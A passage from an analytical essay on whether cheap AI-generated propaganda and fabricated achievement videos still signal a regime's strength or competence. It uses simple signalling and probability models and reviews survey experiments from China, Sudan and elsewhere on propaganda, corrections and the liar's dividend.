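| 1 for the strong, 3 for the weak | 10 − 1 = 9, so it displays | 10 − 3 = 7, so it displays | Nothing |

The gains of 9 and 7 last only until the public learns how little the display now costs.

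Suppose half of all regimes are strong. Once people realize that weak regimes display too, a display no longer tells them which kind they are seeing, and its value to the regime falls from 10 to 5. The strong regime now nets 4 and the weak one 2. Neither can stop, because people would take silence as a sign of weakness. Cheap tools have left the weak regime better off and the strong regime worse off, since it used to net 6. The political scientist Andrew Little describes a similar trap in his essay for the Comparative Politics Newsletter. If the public expects a politician's allies to add three points to every score out of ten, allies who report honestly make him look three points worse than he is. So a regime may keep producing glorifying content long after it has stopped impressing anyone.

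The signal works whenever the display costs the strong regime less than 10 and the weak one more than 10. It can therefore cost the strong regime very little and still work. Costs of 1 and 11, for example, would separate the two regimes as well as 4 and 15 did.

Making more content would let people tell a strong regime from a weak one again only if the weak regime paid more for the same content. In that case, making four times as much at the new prices would cost the strong regime 4 and a weak imitator 12. But a company selling video by the minute charges both the same. People would also have to notice the difference between a feed full of praise and one with four times as much praise competing for the same space.

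### The costs that remain

Those who think displays of power will survive AI have a good reply, which is that most of the cost has always been in getting the praise in front of everybody and making them respect it. Suppose production accounts for only 1 of the strong regime's original cost of 4, and only 1 of the weak regime's 15. If AI makes production free, the costs fall to 3 and 14, and the strong regime is still the only one that can put on the display.

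Much of that remaining cost goes on controlling the channels. Anyone can generate a news bulletin, but a government can't put it on the air at seven every night, as China's does, if its broadcasters, platform owners or provincial governors ignore it. Compelling people to take part costs even more. Asad's regime needed officials who would notice which shops had no portrait of him, and police whom the shopkeepers feared.

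Mockery may even have become harder to silence. A reader of Abandoned Footnotes recalled George Orwell's remark that the goose-step amounts to a soldier's boast, "Yes, I am ugly, and you daren't laugh at me". The tools that make praise cheap make parody equally cheap, so a government that wants its marching unlaughed at has more to suppress. If it succeeds, the absence of parody is stronger evidence of its power than it was before. (Software can also help censors to find parodies, but somebody still has to take them down and punish the people who made them.)

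I would put more weight on this reply if the studies had separated the effect of propaganda from the effect of compulsion, but none did. Huang's students sat through several semesters of compulsory classes, and the Carters' newspapers belong to states that also control much else. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how people respond to a clip in a social media feed, in a country where they can swipe it away and laugh about it.

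### Flattery as proof of loyalty

Dictators also have to worry about their subordinates, all of whom claim to be loyal. According to Little, making them repeat wild lies about the leader's abilities may show which ones really are loyal, an idea he credits to Márquez and to Crabtree, Kern and Siegel. He offers it as a possible motive and does not test it.

The same reasoning applies when the penalty is embarrassment. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 to any official. A loyal official who publicly praises the president's genius at pharmacy looks foolish and loses 4. An official who is secretly in touch with the opposition loses 15, because his friends there will remember the speech and a future government may hold it against him. Only the loyal official makes the speech. But a cynic with no shame and no friends in the opposition passes this test as easily as a true believer does, though a ruler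 who wants obedience may not mind.

An official can now get a forty-line ode from a chatbot in seconds. If the ruler valued odes because they took a weekend to write, AI-written praise doesn't show loyalty, since lazy and disloyal officials can send it too. An ode valued for the embarrassment it causes the official can still show some loyalty, as long as he reads it aloud under his own name to people whose opinion he cares about. But the embarrassment may shrink when everyone has an ode and anyone can privately say that a machine wrote it.

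Rulers can respond by demanding acts that software cannot perform for the flatterer. Wedeen describes one such act from the days after Asad's funeral. One of Rif'at's sons went on television, distanced himself from his father and declared, "We have no father other than Hafiz al-Asad." A chatbot could have written that sentence, but it was hard for a son to say in public.

### Praise that nobody ordered

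All of this assumes that the regime or its officials produce the praise, but often they may not. Little describes Macedonian teenagers who earned thousands of dollars a month in 2016 from false stories aimed at Donald Trump's supporters, and who probably cared little whether readers believed them. If someone makes videos of a president's imaginary railways for money, the videos are evidence that such content attracts clicks, but not that the government can compel anyone. If the clicks come from abroad, they aren't even evidence that the president is popular at home.

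Praise from fans that nobody paid for or demanded is better evidence of popularity than anything a ministry publishes. It may also deter opponents by making them think their neighbours have been won over, an effect known as presumed influence. But one admirer with AI tools and a few dozen accounts can now post a thousand videos in a month, whereas a thousand hand-painted portraits once implied roughly a thousand admirers.

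A government can still show its strength through what it does with other people's work. When Venezuela's state broadcaster aired the House of News bulletins, it gave them the state's endorsement, regardless of who had ordered them. And if a government jails people who make hostile videos while tributes it never commissioned stay up, viewers can infer a good deal about its power.

Viewers may also guess wrongly about who is behind the videos. If people in Burkina Faso assume that the military government organizes the many videos praising Ibrahim Traoré, the government may look more capable than it is, even if strangers make most of them for money. Viewers who assume that strangers make the videos learn little from them about the army's control of the country. A regime that relies on strangers for praise also cannot control when they post, so a video celebrating a victory may appear on the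 day that insurgents overrun a garrison.

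## The case that cheap fabrication loses its credibility

A video of a new dam is evidence of good government only if a bad government would have struggled to produce it. AI makes producing one much easier, so a careful viewer should learn less from the video than before. A short calculation shows roughly how much less.

### What the video is worth as evidence

Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her government is competent. Every competent government can show its people an impressive achievement, and one in five incompetent governments manages to fake one. Out of 200 governments, half of them competent, 100 show a real achievement and 20 show a fake. If she sees an achievement and can't tell whether it is real, she should put the chance that her government is competent at 100 in 120, or 83 per cent. If AI lets 90 of the 100 incompetent governments produce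 a fake, the chance falls to 100 in 190, or about 53 per cent, which is barely higher than her initial estimate.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, gives the general rule that evidence moves a belief only through the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false. In the paper's example, the ratio drops from 5 to about 1.1.

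A ministry cannot make up the loss by releasing more videos, because if it can fake one dam it can fake fifteen. Once she has seen the first video, the other fourteen add nothing. If each were instead a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.1, fifteen would bring her belief back to 83 per cent.

Real viewers may not reason this way. Klincewicz and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it several times. They expect the scale of AI content to strengthen this effect, though they say researchers still have to test this. They also concede that familiar propaganda may no longer persuade more sophisticated audiences.

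As with displays of power, silence would mark a government as incompetent, because every competent one in the example has something to show. But this conclusion depends on every competent government releasing a video. If ten of the 100 competent governments never do, and 90 of the incompetent ones release fakes, then a viewer would put the chance that a government is competent at 50 per cent whether it released a video or stayed silent. Governments with real achievements could therefore choose not to release videos without looking less competent than those that did, provided enough of them made that choice and the public knew it.

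### When some viewers believe everything

Some people will take the video at face value. Suppose 30 per cent of viewers do, so that the dam makes them certain their government is competent, while the rest know about the fakes. If every incompetent government can fake an achievement, the sceptics stay at 50 per cent and average belief is:

*0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 per cent*

When only one in five could fake it, average belief would have been 88 per cent, a gain of 38 points over the starting point. That gain shrinks to 15 points, all of it from the credulous viewers. If half of them learn from experience to doubt, average belief falls from 65 to 57.5 per cent.

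The 30 per cent is an assumption, chosen only for illustration. Szeidl and Szucs (2025) use the same share of receptive voters for the same purpose in the appendix to *A Model of Populism as a Conspiracy Theory*.

*Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) shows with a formal model that credulous people can also change how everyone else behaves. In the model, citizens see a public report that equals the government's true performance plus whatever the government has added. Each then decides how strongly to support the government in public, for example by turning up at rallies. They want their support to match both the true performance and what other people do.

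If nobody is credulous, citizens work out how much the government has added and subtract it, so the propaganda has no effect. If some people are credulous, the informed citizens know that these neighbours will show too much support, and they go part of the way with them to avoid standing out. When the credulous believe the report completely, the share of the exaggeration that informed citizens act on is:

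*r = λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))*

Here *ε* is the credulous share of the population and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. If 30 per cent of people are credulous and *λ* is 0.5, informed citizens behave as if they believed 23 per cent of the exaggeration. If *λ* is 0.9, the figure is 73 per cent, although they still believe none of it. Little speculates that the pressure to conform is generally higher in authoritarian countries, where people can be punished for not conforming.

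In an extension of the model, nobody is credulous, but some people wrongly think that others are. The results are similar, so people could keep publicly supporting the regime only because they think others are credulous. The average belief of 65 per cent in the dam example may therefore understate how many people act as if they were convinced.

An informed citizen can correct an inflated growth rate by subtracting the exaggeration, but she can't do the same with a video of a dam, because the dam either exists or doesn't. So people may see through exaggerated statistics fairly well and still not know which construction videos are real.

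In Little's model, the government also tends to exaggerate most when it gains least from doing so. It holds back when many people are half-inclined to believe it, because too big a lie would make them suspicious. When hardly anyone believes it, exaggerating further loses it little trust. A large number of AI-made tributes is therefore poor evidence that the tributes are working.

The outcome also depends on other sources of news. *Identity-Based Elections* (Herrera and Sethi, 2022) models countries that hold elections but whose governments control the media. In this model, official propaganda works only if citizens are unaware of its bias. If they are aware, it backfires unless the government also censors other media.

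### Models of cheaper persuasion

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) notes that relatively few researchers had studied the cost of generating persuasive messages. Several economists have since modelled what happens when AI lowers that cost, and they disagree about whether the audience adjusts.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. As AI makes this cheaper, the elite moves the public faster towards an even split, because it can cheaply tip a divided public whichever way it later needs. A rival elite can reverse this result, since the rival can tip a divided public just as easily. The model assumes that money always buys a change of opinion and that people do not grow warier as the price falls. It also concerns democracies, where a majority decides.

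*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) takes the opposite approach in a small example about recommendation letters. A professor can write a strong letter for an ordinary student with 4 units of effort, and the employer knows this. In equilibrium, the employer takes letters into account two-thirds of the time. When AI cuts the effort to 1, that falls to one-sixth, because an employer who trusted letters any more often would receive glowing ones for everybody. The professor is also worse off, because the professor can't credibly promise not to use AI. A government that has built a real dam has the same problem, because it can't easily prove that its footage was filmed rather than generated.

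One way out is to offer evidence that AI can't easily replace. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models job applicants of high and low ability who can buy AI help with their applications. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, so both kinds may send the same application, leaving the employer unable to tell them apart. Alternatively, stronger applicants may stay ahead by producing far more elaborate applications, but the extra work can exceed what the AI saves. To stand out with the least effort, they turn first to evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial, but employers can offer only so many trials.

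The political equivalent of a work trial would be to let independent engineers and reporters inspect the dam. A dictator who has shut the newspapers and expelled the foreign press can hardly do this, so even if he governs well, he may have given up the best way to prove it.

### Doubt about true things

Cheap fakes also reduce belief in real achievements. The table again covers the 200 governments, with viewers who know how common fakes are. An incompetent government that can't fake anything scores zero, which is why the average for incompetent governments starts so low.

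| Incompetent governments able to fake an achievement | Average belief that a competent government is competent | Average belief that an incompetent government is competent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

On these assumptions, incompetent governments gain whatever competent ones lose. The sceptical account is therefore worse news for a government that has built thousands of miles of railway than for one that has built none, at least among people who live too far away to have ridden on it. So fakes can lose their credibility and still help bad rulers.

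A bad ruler may also gain from the liar's dividend, a term from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for the advantage liars get when fakes are so common that true evidence can be dismissed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the same kind of calculation as the one above. If five in every hundred clips of soldiers abandoning a garrison are fake, a viewer with nothing else to go on should be 95 per cent sure that a genuine clip is real. If forty are fake, she should be 60 per cent sure, and a general can more plausibly call the clip a deepfake.

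Cameras can attach a signed record of where a recording came from, but this remedy can make genuine recordings without a signature less credible. The same book calculates that with 90 per cent coverage of such records and a 30 per cent rate of fakery, an unsigned recording is only 69 per cent credible even with a strong detector, because viewers have reason to ask why the signature is missing. A villager who films a massacre on an old phone would face this doubt.

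Experiments on the liar's dividend give mixed results. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed over 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by a reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. These false claims raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed to when it was shown on video. In one of the studies using text, opposition to supporting the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The claims did not reliably reduce belief in the scandal, so some respondents may have liked the denial without believing it.

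Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, followed by either a false deepfake claim or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the claim and 3.0 after the apology. But an apology confirms the offence, so part of the gap comes from the damage done by apologising. Viewers' judgement that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the effect.

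Conditions in Sudan are closer to those most people under dictatorships live in. After war broke out in 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, the army's supporters spread the story that the paramilitaries' leader, known as Hemedti, was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, cited by Mohamed (2026) in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, only 52.6 per cent of the 378 respondents who had since seen a video of him believed it was real. The others disbelieved it or were unsure, although AI fakes were still scarce in Sudanese feeds.

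Yet few commenters believed the politician Mubarak Ardol when he blamed AI for an authentic leaked recording of his own conversation. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement and found that 91 per cent distrusted it and 2 per cent believed it. Many said that AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang, and others cited his reputation. Popular comments on one post are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, but the two cases suggest that people doubt what they would rather not believe, whereas the viewer in the worked example doubts every video equally. If so, a popular ruler's admirers may go on trusting footage of his dams while dismissing footage of his retreats.

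### What happened to cover letters

Economists have measured how an audience responds to messages that take little effort to write in a setting far from politics, the job site Freelancer.com. Employers there post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the site gave many of its paying members a button that wrote a letter to fit the job description. Employers could not see who had used it.

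Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed more than five million of these letters, sent before and after the change, and scored each by how closely its wording matched the job post. Before the button was introduced, better-matched letters won noticeably more replies and more work. Afterwards, the link between a letter's score and an employer's reply fell by 52 per cent, and the link with job offers disappeared. The drop came within the first month.

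The link between letters and replies weakened by 69.8 per cent for letters written with the button and by 35.8 per cent for those written without it. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead. As in the table above, honest senders lose credibility because of other people's fakes. Employers gave 22 per cent more weight to a worker's reputation score on the site, which is harder to fake.

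It is harder to say who lost by this. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site and found that a markedly better-tailored letter had once helped a worker as much as cutting the asking price by $26. They then used a model fitted to data from before the AI tools spread to simulate a market in which letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the months they observed.

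These results show that an audience can quickly discount a cheap message without anyone exposing particular fakes. But employers have better reasons to do this than citizens. An employer who believes a bad letter wastes her own money, while a citizen loses nothing by being wrong about a distant dam. A typical job drew about fifty applications, so employers saw the polished letters side by side. They had no loyalty to any applicant, and they could rely on reputation scores instead of the letters, whereas people whose government controls the press have fewer substitutes.

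The link between letters and replies fell more among experienced employers, by 51 per cent for those who had already hired someone on the site and 28.5 per cent for the rest. Viewers who rarely see AI video, or have never seen how the tools work, may resemble the less experienced employers. If they adjust only half as far as they should in the worked example, their belief in the government with the dam would fall from 83 per cent to about 68, rather than to 53.

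## Do false claims of success raise support, and does correction undo them?

A government may gain support by inventing a success, but may lose more than it gained if someone exposes the lie. Xiang and Neo (2024) measured both effects in a survey experiment in China (*Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*). People who read a flattering official claim supported the government more, and most of that gain remained after they learned that experts disputed the claim.

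### A growth rate and a pollution reading

Xiang and Neo analysed answers from 2,186 people recruited online by a Chinese research company in June 2021. About half answered questions about the economy and the rest about air pollution. Within each topic, Xiang and Neo randomly divided people into three groups. One group read only a short neutral passage. Another read the passage and a favourable claim credited to the central government. The third read the passage, the claim and, on a separate page, a correction. Everyone then rated the state of the economy or the air, and their support for the government, from 0 to 100. The two groups that had read the claim also rated how truthful the official figures were.

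The economic claim was that China's economy grew 6.7 per cent in 2016, within the government's target range, and that this showed strong momentum. The correction cited economists in Chicago and Hong Kong who had re-estimated China's growth, and reported that central inspectors and local officials had denounced faked figures in the north-east. The pollution claim was that Beijing's air averaged 85.9 micrograms of fine particles (PM2.5) per cubic metre in 2014, down 4 per cent from the year before. The correction came from a Peking University team that compared the government's hourly readings with those of the US embassy and put the average at 98.57, about 15 per cent higher.

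The table gives each group's marks as points gained over the people who read only the neutral passage.

| Topic and question | Gain after the claim | Gain after the claim and correction | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy: how well it is doing | 8.7 | 5.4 | 62% |
| Economy: support for the government | 6.6 | 4.1 | 62% |
| Air pollution: how good the air is | 9.0 | 5.0 | 56% |
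| Air pollution: support for the government | 9.6 | 7.0 | 73% |

Psychologists call this remaining effect of a corrected claim "continued influence." Readers did take in the correction, since it lowered their ratings of the truthfulness of official figures by about four points on both topics. It lowered support by 2.6 points on each topic, just short of statistical significance. The margin of error runs from zero to a little over five points, so on the economy the correction may have removed most of the gain in support or hardly any of it.

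Communist Party members made up a larger share of the sample than of the population, so Xiang and Neo also analyzed non-members separately. On the economy, non-members kept a 3.7-point gain in support after the correction, which was not statistically significant. Xiang and Neo infer that the correction returned non-members' support to its starting level, but the whole sample kept a similar gain of 4.1 points, and the smaller number of people could explain the loss of significance. On air pollution, non-members kept a gain of 6.0 points.

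### Why a gain might outlast its correction

People may keep an opinion long after forgetting the reason for it. In a later *International Organization* article, Huang distinguishes opinions that last only while people remember the facts behind them from opinions that people update as they read and then store as a general judgement. A correction may come too late to change the second kind. A reader who stops believing a false growth rate may still think the government is doing well.

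Support may also have survived because the corrections left part of each claim intact, a less psychological explanation that Xiang and Neo do not discuss. If officials understated Beijing's pollution by the same proportion in both years, the 4 per cent fall was real, and a careful reader could accept the correction and still think the air was improving. An economy that grew more slowly than officials said may still have grown fast. But nothing would be left of a claim about a new dam once people learned that the dam did not exist, so the experiment may overstate how much support a completely fabricated achievement would keep.

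The economic correction may even have made the central government look good. It described central inspectors exposing cheating in the north-east, which suggests that the national leadership was doing its job and the provinces were not. Xiang and Neo suggest that later studies ask about central and local governments separately.

Xiang and Neo accept that some respondents may have falsified their preferences, so caution could also have raised the ratings. However, the same respondents gave the government lower ratings for truthfulness, which cautious people would probably have avoided.

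Other features of the design limit how far its results apply to synthetic media. Respondents read disputed official statistics that were several years old, and saw no invented footage. The correction came after the claim, unlike a label that marks a video as AI-made while people watch it. The whole questionnaire took about two minutes in a pilot test, so the gains that survived correction had lasted perhaps a minute. Xiang and Neo also kept only people who passed comprehension checks after reading. Attentive readers are probably more easily swayed by what they read, and if more people failed the checks in one group than in another, the groups were no longer comparable.

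### What exposure costs the next time

Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, studied governments' false denials of bad news rather than false claims of success. In 2012, for instance, a Chinese city government said its vice mayor was receiving "vacation-style treatment" when he had fled to a US consulate, and Chinese internet users turned the phrase into a joke.

Wang and Huang showed people in China a rumour about a change to car registration rules. A second group also saw the government deny it, and a third learned that the rumour was true. According to Big Think's *Study*, the denial at first reduced belief in the rumour. People who learned the truth stopped believing the denial and were slightly less satisfied with the government's handling of car registration. Three weeks later, Wang and Huang showed those people a new rumour and a new denial. They were much less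 likely to believe the government than people who had not taken the first survey, and they were still less satisfied. Some of that gap may exist because people who agree to take a second survey differ from new participants.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether a regime loses support by lying, but they compared different groups. Wang and Huang measured satisfaction only among people who had seen the denial, so they compared a government whose lie had been exposed with one whose lie was still believed. Xiang and Neo also found lower support after exposure in that comparison. But they measured support among people who had heard no official lie as well, so only they could test whether the government would have done better to keep quiet.

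On Xiang and Neo's figures, a government would gain from every false claim even if critics exposed all of them. Any harm to the government would have to come later, when people doubt its other announcements, including the true ones. Xiang and Neo did not test a second statement, but Wang and Huang did, and they found that doubt carries over from one denial to another on a similar subject. Nobody has shown that doubt about a fake railway carries over to a real one, though the sceptical account of synthetic media predicts this.

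### Correcting what people already believe

Huang's later article starts from beliefs that years of propaganda may have helped to create. In March 2020, Huang asked 2,330 people in China to guess figures that few citizens can check for themselves: the results of five opinion polls about their country and the score that users of an international film site had given *Amazing China*, a patriotic documentary. Of these people, 97.5 per cent guessed too high more often than too low. In one poll, 22.6 per cent of Hong Kong residents had a positive view of the mainland government, but the typical guess was 56.6 per cent.

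In spring 2021 Huang put similar questions to 2,545 other people and told some of them the real results. Among those who were told, beliefs about China's reputation moved by more than 20 points. Their opinions of China and its system of government, and their hopes for its role in the world, fell by five or six points. Most of the change remained two to four weeks later.

That is about twice the drop in support that Xiang and Neo's corrections caused. Huang used published polls to correct several beliefs at once, just after people had committed to guesses that turned out to be badly wrong. Xiang and Neo corrected a single figure by setting one authority against another. If these differences in method explain the gap, a fact-checker who shows that ten hospitals do not exist should reduce support far more than one who disputes a growth rate. But Huang's study can't show whether correction removes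 all the support that propaganda had added, because almost everyone in China has been exposed to propaganda.

*Where the Grass Seems Greener* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 11,377 people in Argentina, a democracy, during the 2023 presidential election. Participants who received evidence against the belief that populist and authoritarian governments perform well economically revised their beliefs and became less likely to support candidates they associated with such politics. Academic sources and newspapers influenced them more than social media did. But according to the paper's summary, people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted wanted less further information. Someone who has accepted one correction may therefore avoid the next, which is easier where the state controls most of the news.

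### Records that people know at first hand

In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the "zero-COVID" lockdowns, and in early December the government dropped nearly all the restrictions. After praising the restrictions for more than two years, state media had to praise their removal. That month Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, showed 3,314 people genuine excerpts from Xinhua, the state news agency.

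Some people read a message in favour of reopening, written either softly, with medical experts comparing the Omicron variant to seasonal flu, or harshly, in commands and slogans. Others first read a November message defending zero-COVID in the same style. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. Everybody then judged, on a seven-point scale, whether the COVID policy of the past three years had been a success. (Yang and Zhu also asked about willingness to protest, which bears on displays of power.)

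None of the messages improved people's opinion of the government's record, though the control group's average of 5.1 out of 7 left room for it to rise. People who had read both soft messages, and so had seen experts cited for opposite policies a month apart, rated the government 0.16 points lower. That is 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the drop caused by Xiang and Neo's correction. It was the only one of the four effects on performance ratings that was statistically significant, though Yang and Zhu had predicted it before they collected the data.

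The messages did shift opinions about policy. People who read only a reopening message were more in favour of reopening, whatever its style. Yang and Zhu suspect that some already held this view and now felt safe to say so.

Yang and Zhu's respondents had lived for three years under the policy they were judging, and none of the messages told them about a success they hadn't already heard of. Xiang and Neo's readers had no independent growth figure to compare with the official one. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, and it suggests that a fabricated achievement is most likely to work where people can't check it themselves.

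Researchers also tend to find that messages affect the opinions they address. In *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2020) made videos that imitated Chinese state television news, and viewers adopted the videos' policy positions for up to 48 hours. The nationalist videos that Mattingly and Yao tested, described earlier, likewise changed feelings about foreigners but not ratings of the government. Neither experiment tested claims that the government had delivered something, so neither is good evidence that such claims fail.

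### Willing and unwilling readers

In most of these experiments, people had to read what the researchers gave them, but someone with a phone can scroll past it. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Xiaoxiao Shen, 2025) reports six online experiments, run between 2019 and 2021 with about 800 people each, that tested whether this matters. One group had to read a propaganda article, another had to read an ordinary news article, and a third could choose between the two from their headlines.

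Shen could not see what a person who chose the ordinary article would have thought after reading the propaganda. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain the same share of people who would choose propaganda. Call that share *α*, and call the groups' average support for the regime *T* (propaganda), *C* (ordinary news) and *S* (free choice). The choice group differs from the ordinary-news group only because its willing readers read propaganda, so:

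*effect on willing readers = (S − C) / α*

By the same reasoning, the choice group differs from the propaganda group only because its unwilling readers escaped:

*effect on unwilling readers = (T − S) / (1 − α)*

Across the six experiments, propaganda raised support by 0.171 points on an index of eight questions, including trust in and satisfaction with the government. Support rose by 0.460 points among people who would have avoided the propaganda, but did not change significantly (−0.054) among those who would have chosen it. Shen had predicted that people would instead resist what they had to read. The unwilling readers also rated the issues in the articles as more important and easier to understand, and Shen suggests that they persuaded themselves the reading had been worth their time.

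A simpler possibility is that having a choice itself affects people's answers, which the formulas assume it does not. Shen's figures imply that about 56 per cent of people chose the propaganda. At that rate, the three averages would come out exactly as Shen found them if the propaganda moved everyone by the same 0.171 points and people assigned an article, on any subject, answered 0.126 points more favourably than people who picked their own. In China, people who have no say in what they read may take a survey for an official exercise and answer more carefully. The six repetitions of the experiment do not help to rule this out, because they all share the assumption.

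Zhang and Liu, whose analysis of Chinese state media posts appears earlier, used a design that avoids this difficulty. In two waves of experiments with about 8,700 people, they asked each person which of two headlines they would rather read, if either, and then assigned everyone an article at random, so they could tell who had received an article they would have chosen. Serious propaganda did not persuade people on average, but it did persuade those who would have chosen it. These readers tended to be older, poorer and less educated.

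This contradicts Shen, but the comparison is inexact. Shen asked about support for the regime, whereas Zhang and Liu's finding about willing readers rests partly on how people felt about the United States after reading about the Winter Olympics. Still, Zhang and Liu observed each person's choice, while Shen had to infer it from group averages.

### What entertainment costs

Zhang and Liu also tested whether a more entertaining style attracts readers, using topics that included a claim of national success. When a serious headline announced that all 832 of China's poverty-stricken counties had been "cleared", 49 per cent of people chose to read the story over one about American unemployment. When a chatty headline about a helicopter that had spent a year building a road replaced it, only 24 per cent chose the anti-poverty story. A headline about a beautiful meteor shower drew readers away from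 the propaganda and brought in no new ones. A single helicopter headline is weak evidence, but stories about the anti-corruption campaign and the Winter Olympics gave similar results.

People who had to read the articles felt no warmer towards the government, whichever style they read. The group that read nothing rated their warmth towards the government at 63 on a 100-point scale, and reading a serious article about the anti-corruption campaign changed the rating by less than a point. The margin of error is about plus or minus three and a half points, so a gain as large as the 6.6 points in Xiang and Neo's economic experiment is very unlikely here. However, warmth is not the same as support, and by 2022 Chinese readers had heard about the anti-corruption campaign for years.

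Zhang and Liu estimated what would happen if a whole channel switched from serious stories to entertaining ones. Allowing for the readers who would leave, they put feelings towards the United States at 40.6 out of 100 with the entertaining channel and 33.8 with the serious one. The propaganda was meant to make people like America less, so the entertaining channel did worse. Zhang and Liu treat the gap as statistically significant, but if the two estimates are independent, it is only about 1.6 times its standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold. The evidence that entertainment drives away serious readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that their leaving changes anyone's opinions.

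Zhang and Liu used headlines and short articles, and they warn that their results may not apply to short videos, films or songs. AI-made fantasies about a president may attract people who never read newspapers. But a state broadcaster that replaced its news with them might lose the viewers the news had some effect on.

### Familiar messages and pooled results

How much people have already heard may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Two working papers from AidData, a research lab that tracks foreign aid, tested how Chinese propaganda affects support for aid to other countries. Shuyuan Shen's *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, which surveyed 2,954 people, found that messages about the economic and political benefits raised support, especially among those who had seen little news on the subject. *Framing Foreign Aid* reports no average effect from similar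 messages and attributes this to respondents' long exposure to them.

An invented achievement is news to people the first time they hear of it. This gives it an advantage over a slogan they have heard since primary school, and may partly explain why an unfamiliar figure influenced Xiang and Neo's readers. The advantage will probably be gone once people have heard many such claims.

Researchers have begun to pool these experiments. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, presented at a conference in April 2026, re-analyses earlier studies and finds that propaganda improves opinions of a regime's performance to a similar degree across many audiences and political contexts. The two-sentence conference summary gives no effect sizes. Another conference paper combines 36 studies of how persuasive Chinese propaganda is, which shows how much of this evidence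 comes from China.

*The consequences of political persuasion in Greater China*, a doctoral dissertation, contradicts the claim that audiences respond alike. It concludes that persuasion works better on people who already lean towards the regime or whose families benefit from state patronage, and that it sometimes backfires with others. Single experiments are poor at settling this, because the difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A study large enough to show that propaganda works is therefore often too small to show for whom. Pooling many studies should help, which is a reason to give the 2026 result some weight even without the numbers.

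Pooling studies can't correct a fault that most of them share. Yang and Zhu point out that researchers have mostly tested propaganda in calm times, when people have little reason to resist it, so the average may overstate its effect. Most of the experiments also have people read something they might otherwise have skipped, and question them minutes later.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies showed people a realistic AI-made video of an achievement that never happened, told them it was fake, and then asked them about the government weeks later. Talgatova notes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion are still unclear in general.

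Such an experiment would need four groups. As in Xiang and Neo's design, one would see no video, one would see the fake video, and one would see it and then be told it was fake. The fourth would see footage of a real achievement, to show whether a fake raises support as much as the truth does. Several weeks later, everyone would hear about a new, real achievement. If people who had been told about the fake believed this news less than people who had never seen the fake, the lie would have damaged the government's credibility in a way that a single questionnaire misses. Asking people beforehand which videos they would watch, as Zhang and Liu did with headlines, would show whether the effect reaches anyone outside a survey.

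A study testing whether this support lasts would have to be large. Huang cites Coppock's analysis of twelve experiments that re-interviewed the same people, in which effects shrank to about a third of their original size after ten days. At that rate, the 4.1 points of support that survived correction in Xiang and Neo's economic experiment would fall to about 1.4. Judging by how widely their respondents' answers seem to have varied, researchers would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably, compared with the 360 or so that Xiang and Neo had.

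*Still Watching, Less Persuaded* shows that a longer study is feasible even in a country at war. In the study, 1,176 Russians analysed the reporting patterns of television news for four weeks and were surveyed two weeks later. Some analysed only state channels, while others compared these with independent ones. Support for the regime fell in both groups, but trust in state media did not.

The harder obstacle is ethical. Researchers normally tell people at the end of a study which parts were untrue, and rely on this to undo any harm. Xiang and Neo chose real government statements partly for ethical reasons. If they are right that false claims keep influencing people after correction, people who watched a video of an invented dam would leave the study thinking better of their government than when they arrived, even after being told that the dam did not exist. Researchers could reduce the problem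 by using fakes that are already circulating and recruiting people who have already seen them.

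## Does knowing that a video is AI-made weaken it?

Since 1 September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, which can tell people that a video is AI-made while they are still watching it. If the sceptical account is right, such a label should make a video of a fabricated achievement much less persuasive, but if Shirikov is right, supporters who watch for comfort and pride should hardly mind it.

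### China's labelling rules

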